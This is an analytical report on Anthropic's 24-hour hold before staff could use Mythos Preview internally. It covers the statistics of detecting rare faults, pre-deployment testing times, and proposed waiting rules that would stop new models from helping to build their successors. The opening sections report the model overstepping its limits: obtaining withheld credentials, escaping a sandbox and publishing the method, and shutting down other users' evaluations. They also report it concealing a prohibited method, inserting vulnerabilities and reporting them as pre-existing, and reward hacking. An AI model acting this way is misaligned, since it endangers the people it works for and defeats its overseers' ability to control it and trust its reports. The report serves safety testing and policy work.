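In several cases the model gained access to things that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services and for source control, the system that stores the company's code. It occasionally kept trying despite explicit software warnings to stop. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help with technical material, and the model posted it on a public website, which the employee had not wanted.

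A few incidents involved concealment. In one, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined the model's internal activity during episodes like this and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

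The best-known incident came from a test of a version that staff were already using. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The hold had also relied heavily on simulated users, so its tests could in principle have caught this kind of fault.

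Anthropic's monitoring software found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million. Both were so rare that a one-day test could easily have missed them.

Anthropic is fairly confident that in all these cases the model had no hidden goal and was trying to finish a user's task by unacceptable means. If so, the main finding of the hold was correct, and the model apparently would not turn against the company. The team had mostly asked about that risk, but the harm came from the model trying too hard to do what an employee had asked.

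### Why the hold missed these faults

In a later review, Anthropic described the exercise as a rough go/no-go check on the most acute risks. It concluded that the team had not tested the model hard enough on long agentic tasks, the main concern.

The AI model that plays the user in an automated audit has trouble faking a very long working session convincingly. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so the team would have needed a large number of these sessions to see them. A longer hold would have allowed more sessions, but it would not have made them more like real work on a company network.

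Restricting access also made the tests less thorough. Anthropic wanted few people to use the model until the team had checked it, but a few people cannot think of the variety of tasks that a whole company will. With only 24 hours, the testers concentrated on blatant failures, which they could check quickly, for example by asking the model to steal its own weights. Testing how it behaves six hours into a frustrating task takes at least six hours.

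Another difficulty is that most of the tests measured the model's inclinations, while the extra risk came from what it could do and the work people gave it. On these tests, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic compares the new model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because they hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff came to trust Mythos Preview and often gave it more permissions and less supervision than earlier models.

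The replay test looks like the most realistic of the set, but its prompts probably weakened it. They came from a week when staff were using older models, so they reflected what staff trusted those models to do. They could not include the more ambitious jobs that people came up with once they had a better agent.

During training, before the internal launch, Anthropic had seen reward hacking that loosely resembled the later incidents. Reward hacking is when a model in reinforcement learning learns to earn its rewards through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. This caused some concern, but the company could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over into real use.

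Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training process and found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It escalated its access in some way in about 0.2%. These rates cannot be compared directly with those from internal use, where the monitoring software counted individual outputs rather than whole tasks. But training had already produced many examples of a fault that testers would struggle to find in a day. The team needed a way to check whether the same thing would happen in the tools that staff use.

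### What became of the hold

Anthropic promised to repeat the hold for future models but did not commit to a length, so a later hold could be shorter or longer than 24 hours. It also said it was investing in rehearsals and in more tests that run inside its real agent software.

The step was still part of the company's safety work six months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's "pre-internal-deployment review process". The section is in a chapter on misalignment, which mainly covers Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and an unreleased model called Model 2. The chapter also covers monitoring of internal use, sandboxing, and software that blocks dangerous actions, so the review is one of several protections.

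By then Anthropic had raised its estimate of the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report also mentions a Model 1, broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, that Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer can therefore keep a model in limited internal use indefinitely.

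Thezvi also lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems the report covers. This matters for judging the hold on Mythos Preview because Anthropic relied on monitored use to find problems the hold had missed. If some agents run unmonitored, the developer has no second chance to catch those problems.

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in an essay by Dario Amodei, that it had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It limited internal use while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", Scripps News reported. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two separate steps from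 the same essay: a delay of at least six weeks before the company starts pretraining its next model, and the 14-day wait before research on successors.

The November case looks stricter than the February one. In February the tests had to fit into 24 hours, whereas in November staff apparently had to wait until the testers were ready. The comparison is tentative because neither news outlet names the model, gives the length of the delay or reports what the tests found. But if the delay was a serious setback, Anthropic was willing to give up something valuable to keep a model from its own staff, compared with the loss of about a day in February.

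Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before deploying a new frontier model internally.

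### Was the first hold worth running?

Anthropic thinks the hold was useful, although it admits that the hold missed the most concerning behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology called the review an important and overlooked detail of the company's documentation. A sceptic could reply that the hold changed nothing, because the team recommended going ahead, staff got the model a day later, and the incidents happened anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that the hold prevented any harm.

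A check like this is mainly useful when a model fails it, though the sceptic is right about the outcome here. If the snapshot had been willing to copy out its weights on request, monitoring might have recorded the theft but could not have brought the weights back. The one-day hold tested for this kind of harm before anyone was exposed to it. The faults it missed were serious, but Anthropic judged the risk from them manageable and corrected many of them by changing the training several times. It found no clear cases of concealment in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings.

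A more serious objection is that passing the check may make people overconfident. Research leaders may treat a successful review as evidence that the model is safe for general use, and employees may then supervise it less. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models, though probably more because of their own good experience with it than because of the review. The company also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. Small-scale pilot use produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, but these versions had faults that Anthropic did not yet understand.

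The hold was therefore worth running as a test for sudden, irreversible harm. Its result justified letting staff begin to use the model, but only under close monitoring and without broad permissions, because the team had learned little about long tasks. Anthropic could have gotten most of the same benefit with less risk by opening internal use in steps, starting with tasks in which mistakes were easy to reverse.

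### A checklist for a first hold

A developer planning its first hold can use what Anthropic learned, together with some precautions that follow from it.

1. Choose the trigger before training ends. Unexpectedly strong general capability is enough, because evidence of a specific danger may arrive only after staff have started using the model.
2. Block agentic use in the tools themselves, so that the hold does not depend on every employee reading an announcement. Give access to a named testing group.
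3. Rehearse all the tests on an earlier snapshot. If a broken test takes two hours to repair, the team loses 8% of a 24-hour hold.
4. Start with harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of weights or keys. If the model fails one of these tests, stop there and keep the block in place.
5. Run long tasks in realistic copies of the company's systems, and put obstacles in the way. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was most likely to try to get round a restriction when it lacked access that it needed, or when an outage or a bug stopped its work. A test in which everything functions properly will miss this.
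6. Collect tasks from many teams but let only the testers run them. This gives a small group some of the variety of a whole company. Ask each team for jobs that were too hard for the previous model, since staff will try those first.
7. Turn strange behaviour in training into a test. If the model has taken a forbidden shortcut to earn a reward, give it a similar opportunity in the tools that staff use.
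8. Treat the planned length as a minimum. Extend the hold when a result is unexplained or the long tasks have not finished, and decide in advance who can order the extension.
9. Attach conditions to the clearance. Begin with few permissions and full monitoring, tell staff about the faults already found, and name the person who can withdraw access at any hour.
10. Decide which changes to the model require another hold. Anthropic held back the first deployable version of Mythos Preview, but its staff went on to use several versions as training continued, and a later version may have faults that the first did not.
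11. After a month, compare the incidents in real use with the results of the hold. For each serious fault that the team missed, write a test that would have caught it, and run that test on the next model before staff can use it.

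## How long a hold must last to find rare faults

How long a hold must last depends on how rare the fault is, how heavily testers use the model, and what share of the model's faults reviewers notice. A fault that appears in one use out of ten will turn up within minutes of testing, but one that appears once in a million uses may go unseen for months.

### The detection formula

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, and each use is independent of the others, like a roll of a die. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

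1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the testers need enough uses to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn has to be about 3, which means n has to be about 3/p. Finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses. After 1,000 uses, the chance of having seen it is only 63%.

Reviewers also miss some faults. If they notice a fraction d of the faults that occur, they need about 3/(pd) uses, so reviewers who catch half of the faults need twice as many uses as reviewers who catch them all.

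Testers who see no fault in n uses can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below 3/n, assuming they would have noticed any fault. After 10,000 uses without a fault, the rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300. When a developer repairs a rare fault, confirming the repair takes about as many uses as finding the fault did.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview attempted to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. At those rates, finding one case would take an average of more than 10,000 completions for the first fault and more than 500,000 for the second. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can contain hundreds. In some of the dishonest cases, an early version asked to find vulnerabilities in a program inserted new ones and reported them as if they had been there all along.

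The traffic figures in the table below (fifty testers each making 200 completions a day, and a company making a million a day) are invented for illustration.

| | Attempts to get round restrictions | Clearly dishonest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| Completions for a 95% chance of seeing one | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| Time for fifty testers | 3 days | 150 days |
| Time for fifty testers if reviewers notice half | 6 days | 300 days |
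| Time for the whole company | 43 minutes | 36 hours |

In a 24-hour hold, the fifty testers would have a 63% chance of seeing an attempt to get round restrictions and a 2% chance of seeing dishonest behaviour. The real requirements could be higher, because Anthropic gave its rates as upper limits and the faults may be rarer than the table assumes. They could also be lower, because Anthropic's monitoring software probably missed some faults. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, and testers would need about three million whole sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

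### Why a small group misses rare faults

A fault has to happen before anybody can see it, so a developer that limits the model to a few people also delays the discovery of its faults. If the model tries to get round restrictions at a rate of 0.01%, the fifty testers would encounter one attempt a day and the whole company a hundred. If reviewers need two days to notice the problem and shut off access, there would be two incidents in the small group and two hundred across the company. But dishonest behaviour is rarer, and would occur on average once every 50 days in the small group and twice a day across the company.

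A small group also does fewer kinds of work. Suppose only 1% of employees do the kind of task that triggers a certain fault. If the developer picks fifty employees at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them does it, and then even a year-long hold would not reveal the fault.

Developers can make up some of the missing volume with automated testing. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit runs 2,300 sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 written scenarios. If the sessions were independent, a fault that appears in one session out of 770 would have a 95% chance of showing up at least once. That is too few sessions to find the rarest faults at their everyday rates, but many of the scenarios deliberately give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and a fault that is rare in ordinary work may be common in them.

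The easiest way to shorten a hold is to make the fault more likely. Lack of access was one trigger for Mythos Preview's attempts to get round restrictions. If withholding access raised the rate of these attempts from 0.01% to 1% (again an invented figure), 300 completions would be enough instead of 30,000. This works only for faults that somebody has thought to provoke, and it doesn't show how often the fault will occur in normal use.

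Another way to get more volume and variety is to let more people use the model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. Millions of users would find faults that no testing group could. But this wait protects only the next model, because the public would face the current model's faults from the first day. It suits a model whose faults are tolerable in conversation but dangerous in AI research. It is a poor way to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

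### What a larger sample cannot fix

The formula works only if each use is an independent trial. A thousand runs of the same prompt may all succeed or fail for the same reason, in which case testers learn little more from them than from ten runs. Anthropic's audit has about two sessions per scenario, so if the scenario alone determined whether a fault appeared, the 2,300 sessions would count as only about 1,150 trials.

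The value of p can also differ between testing and real use, and then a larger test sample only gives a more precise estimate of its value in testing.

Evaluation awareness is one reason for such a difference. About 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts showed signs of it. If the model always behaved well in those tests, and they were a random 29%, testers would need only about 1.4 times as many uses, or 42,000 instead of 30,000. But they are probably not random. An unguarded password looks much more like a trap than a request to rename a file does, so the model may be most likely to detect a test when it has a chance to do harm. In the worst case, it never misbehaves when it detects a test, and no number of such tests will reveal the fault.

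Anthropic considered 29% low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Joey KL is less confident in such tests. In *Joey KL's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he writes that the leading models have recently become dramatically more aware of when they are being evaluated. He wants developers to add gradual deployment for further assurance, because it is hard to build tests that an increasingly intelligent model cannot tell from real use.

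Long tasks also limit how short a hold can be. A developer can run a thousand copies of a five-day task at once but must still wait five days for the first result. Shorter tasks are a poor substitute if the fault appears only after days of setbacks or once the model has built up a long memory. A long task is also more likely to contain a rare fault, because persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI observed of its own long-running model. If each completion carries a 0.01% risk, a task with 5,000 completions has a 39% chance of containing at least one fault.

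Finally, somebody has to examine the results. Reading 1.5 million completions at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, so software has to do most of the checking. Even if it wrongly flagged only one completion in 1,000, it would raise 1,500 false alarms alongside about three real faults. Reviewers tired of false alarms will dismiss some real faults, which lowers d and lengthens the required hold.

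### How long testing has lasted

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, for six months but was giving testers only days to evaluate its newer model o3. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one tester who called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

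Published figures for outside testers are more uneven. miclchen compiled them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR, which appears often in the list, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The AI Security Institute is a British government body, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart.

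| Model and launch | Tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | OpenAI began recruiting about 7 months before; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
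| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

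Testing times fell from months to days by September 2024, but have since varied between three working days and about four weeks, with no steady trend. For o3, one tester had weeks with the model while others complained of having days. The list leaves out the developers' own tests and any model whose testing time nobody disclosed. Testers who got access seven days before a launch also may not have worked for all seven.

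Most of these periods are shorter than regulators and evaluators have proposed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Among the models in the table since September 2024, only GPT-5 had a period that long, and only if all four weeks of METR's access are counted.

Heidecke's defence is partly right, because the formula depends on the number of uses, not days. The Tech Portal, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours testing GPT-5.6 in 2026. A GPU is the type of processor that runs these models, and 10,000 of them could do that work in under three days. Automation can therefore find common faults in short tasks much faster than people can, but it helps less with long tasks, and somebody still has to invent the tests.

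Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take significant time, which more processors would not have shortened much.

Testers were still short of time in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting days with a model where they had once had weeks. It also found that good tests of a model's hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build, since larger tests use more computing power. A developer that keeps the number of testing days constant may therefore still test each new model less thoroughly.

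### A fixed number of days

A law could stop competition from shortening the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed in November that developers be required to wait at least X calendar days before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because groups of agents, long tasks and memory produce faults that are hard to find in short tests.

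The waiting period would start when the developer files a hash of the snapshot with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version went through the wait. The developer would file snapshots throughout training and could keep training during each wait. annawang also considered blocking training of the next snapshot, but thought that developers would then submit fewer snapshots for testing. Stopping training would also create an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate unused and may cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumes.

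The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any snapshot, from any phase of training, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named snapshot early to deal with a specific incident. For example, the developer might have just trained a patched version that could counter a harmful model already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

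The proposal leaves several questions open, including the size of the penalty, the deadline for confirming an emergency permission, and how much better a model must be to count as "substantially more capable". The hardest is how to treat changes to a model during the wait. If testers find a fault on day nine of ten and the developer retrains the model, the new weights have a new fingerprint and need another ten days. Restarting the wait is sensible because the repair may have introduced other faults, but it also gives the developer a reason to leave a minor fault alone. annawang mentions the option of counting the wait from any snapshot "sufficiently similar" to the one that staff eventually use. That would remove the extra wait for small repairs, but somebody would have to judge the similarity, and a small change in training can alter behaviour unexpectedly.

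If a developer files snapshots continually, the rule delays its work less than it first appears to. After the first ten days, its staff would always have a recent version to use, though it would be at least ten days old.

The length of the hold matters most for the rarest faults. In ten days, the fifty hypothetical testers would almost certainly see an attempt to get round restrictions, but would have only an 18% chance of seeing dishonest behaviour. In 90 days, that chance would rise to 83%. These figures assume that the testers work every day, which a waiting period alone cannot guarantee. A law would also need to set a minimum amount of testing, because otherwise a developer could file the fingerprint and do very little until the hold ended.

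### Holds that end when a condition is met

A developer can hold a model back until some condition is met, rather than until a set date. OpenAI did this with its long-running model in 2026, when it restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the same idea to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would extend the pause to competitors. When a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, other developers would pause related work, and they would resume only after adequate precautions were in place.

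A conditional hold can last as long as the problem does, whereas a fixed one may end while testers are still investigating a fault or continue after they have resolved it. But a conditional hold gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to declare the condition met quickly. Under a fixed hold, the developer gains nothing by rushing the tests, and outsiders can check whether it waited by looking at the dates.

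*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticizes a condition OpenAI set for itself, which was to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met its "Critical" standard. The post calls this circular because OpenAI had never published the standard, so outsiders would learn nothing even if its safety committee followed the process perfectly. It argues that companies should publish their criteria before they decide whether a model has met them. This is a good objection to secret conditions, but it does not apply to a condition that an outsider could check.

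A developer could use the detection formula to set such a condition. It might require that reviewers who catch at least 90% of faults examine 33,000 completions of realistic work and find no attempt to get around restrictions. The developer can measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting known faults among the transcripts and counting how many they find.

The developer would also have to limit or disclose repeated attempts. A model that still has the fault at a rate of 0.01% has about a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. If the developer makes ten trivial changes and retests after each one, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The clearance record should therefore include every failed attempt, and a new version should pass on fresh tasks.

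The two methods work better together. The hold then has a fixed minimum length that no result can shorten, and a condition that can extend it. Anthropic did this when it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

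A developer can set the minimum hold by taking the longer of two periods and adding time for review. The first period is 3/(pd) divided by the number of uses its testers make in a day, and the second is the length of the longest task it needs to test. With the fifty testers, a fault rate of 0.01% and reviewers who notice half of the faults, the first period is six days. If the longest task takes ten days and the review takes two, the hold should last at least twelve days.

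The same calculation for dishonest behaviour at 0.0002% gives 300 days before review, which few developers would accept. Developers can run tests designed to provoke such faults, but some will probably first appear in ordinary use. This is another reason to give staff only narrow permissions when the hold ends.

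## Keeping a new model from helping to build its successor

A developer can clear a model for internal use but bar staff from using it for research that makes later models more capable. Staff may still test the model, and perhaps use it for other jobs. Anthropic announced a rule of this kind, meant to slow development, on 30 November 2026.

### Why the loop worries people

AI developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and some of this work goes into the next model. If the next model is better at research, the one after it may take less time to build. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

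Amodei describes the use of AI to build AI as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations on its chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks AI may soon be capable of it. Researchers have warned that such systems could be hard to monitor, control and align. If each model quickly produces the next, people also have less time to study each one.

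The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic's models help build their successors. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

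Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how they could be consistent with only a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation.

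Cotra's argument starts from the two sources of a model's capability, the computing power used in training and the better methods that get more out of it. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If they used to account for between half and two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. She uses a range of 2 to 3 for this speed-up to allow for uncertainty about its size and AI's share in it, which means 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times as much. The calculation is rough, but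 the result is close to what the staff reported.

Cotra is more worried that the speed-up could compound. If a model that makes researchers ten times as productive helps build one that makes them twenty times as productive, the next step comes sooner still. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

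Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. The finding also surprised some specialists. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

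Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its stock-market filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. There was a similar disagreement about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A waiting rule that covers every new frontier model avoids this problem because nobody has to measure the acceleration before the rule takes effect.

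### The 14-day rule and the proposed law

Under its new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. As worded, the rule does not cover safety and security work. A new model could therefore look for security flaws in the company's network immediately, but could not help design a more efficient training method until the waiting period ended.

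Amodei argued that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The company adopted the rule voluntarily and as an experiment, so it can also shorten the wait or drop the rule.

For the whole industry, Amodei proposed a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a qualified government agency could extend substantially. He wanted a principled line between routine uses of AI in research and full RSI, which he considers dangerous and ill-advised for any company. A waiting period would draw that line by time, so that every model could eventually help with research, but only after people had had at least two months to study it.

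The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has discussed a much stricter rule. Under it, only models trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research and development, as annawang quotes it. (annawang's own proposal of a compulsory testing period would bar all internal use except safety testing, but for less time.)

| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law | Nine-month rule |
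|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wait | 14 days, perhaps longer later | 60 to 90 days at first | Nine months after training |
| Models that must wait | Any new frontier model | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Any AI model |
| Work that must wait | Improving the capabilities of future models | Improving the capabilities of future frontier models | All AI research and development |

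The length of the waiting period makes a large difference in practice. Anthropic finished training an internal model, Model 4, in September or October 2026. Under the 14-day rule, its researchers could have used Model 4 on 30 November. Under a 60-day rule, they would still have been waiting on that date if training had ended after 1 October. Under the nine-month rule, they could have used little newer than the first snapshots of Mythos Preview, which staff received in late February. At Anthropic's present pace, nine months brings about as much progress as 17 months did before October 2025.

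### How much time a wait gains

A 14-day wait does not delay the next model by 14 days, because research continues with the old model. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days, researchers using the old model get through work that would have taken w/s days with the new one. The time lost is therefore:

w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s)

The table below applies this formula to three invented values of s.

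| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.3 times | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |

A value of about 1.3 seems reasonable for now. Anthropic's staff reported twice as much benefit from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling labour productivity makes research about 1.4 times as fast. That gain may have come from more than one new model, so the gain from a single model could be smaller.

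Under this formula, a single wait can never delay research by more than its own length, but the delays add up. If researchers finish one model three days late, they also start using it three days late, and its own wait then delays the next model further. Over ten successive models, each making research 1.3 times as fast as the one before, a 14-day wait for each model would lose about 32 days in total, and a 60-day wait about 138. These totals apply if each wait ends before the next model is ready, which may not be true of 60-day waits, since Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October.

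A more detailed forecast also suggests that the delays accumulate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

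| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

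In both rows of the table, the delay to the second milestone is roughly twice as long as the wait. Under the simple formula, a single wait could not cause a delay that long, so Lifland's figures fit the idea that losses add up over several models.

A waiting rule also limits how quickly models can help to build their successors. With a 60-day wait, a model that finishes training on 1 January cannot contribute to a successor before March, however capable it is. At most six models a year could help to build the next one. With a 14-day wait the limit is 26, and with a nine-month wait it is one or two. These limits hardly matter while people still need a month or more to produce a new model, but they would matter a great deal if AI could do it in a week, which is probably the best argument for calling the rule a speed limit.

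### Is 14 days too short to matter?

For one model, 14 days is very little. A loss of three days is smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in a training schedule, and two weeks give safety researchers little time to respond to what they learn. Lifland still considers the commitment "non-negligible" because its effect accumulates, and he thinks it gives Anthropic useful practice at slowing down this way. He also welcomes the 60-to-90-day proposal but wants a longer period, because he thinks a delay of much more than a few months is necessary.

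The better reason for the 14-day rule is that it gives Anthropic practice. The company has to decide which projects count as capability research, block the new model from them, and find out how much its researchers lose by working without it. If it learns this while a mistake would set it back only a few days, it can extend the wait later without inventing the procedure in an emergency. But a limit of 26 rounds a year would not by itself prevent very rapid self-improvement, so the rule will protect against that only if Anthropic lengthens the wait.

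### Can a developer get round it?

Safety and capability research often overlap. If a new model helps researchers stop reward hacking, the next model will be more honest, but probably also better at its tasks, because it has learned to do them properly. A security review of the training software may uncover a bug that was slowing down training. A researcher could do either job in good faith and still speed up the next model's development.

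A developer under pressure could relabel capability projects as safety work. It could reduce this risk by barring the new model from all research by default and exempting safety projects one at a time. Staff would have to justify each exemption before starting, and a named person would record why the project qualified. A stricter rule could allow no exemptions, but safety researchers would then have to use a weaker model during a wait meant to give them time to catch up.

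The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's proposal leaves another gap. A company could internally release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the one before, and never have to wait. The law could close this gap with the test in annawang's proposal, which compares each version with the last model that completed its wait. Lifland assumes no such gap in his estimate, so a law with one would gain less time than he calculates.

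The rule is still useful even with some leakage. If the new model contributes to a few borderline projects but stays out of the main research programme, the developer still loses most of the speed-up during the wait. Outsiders would find large-scale evasion harder to detect than a missed launch date, because the evasion would happen entirely inside the company.

### What if rivals do not wait?

The leading American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is normally six to twelve months at most, as Amodei noted in an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. A developer that waits alone therefore risks losing its position. With a 14-day wait, the time it could lose is small at first, about three days per model if s is 1.3, and reaches about four weeks by Lifland's second milestone. A company with a lead of a few months could lose that much time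 and still be ahead.

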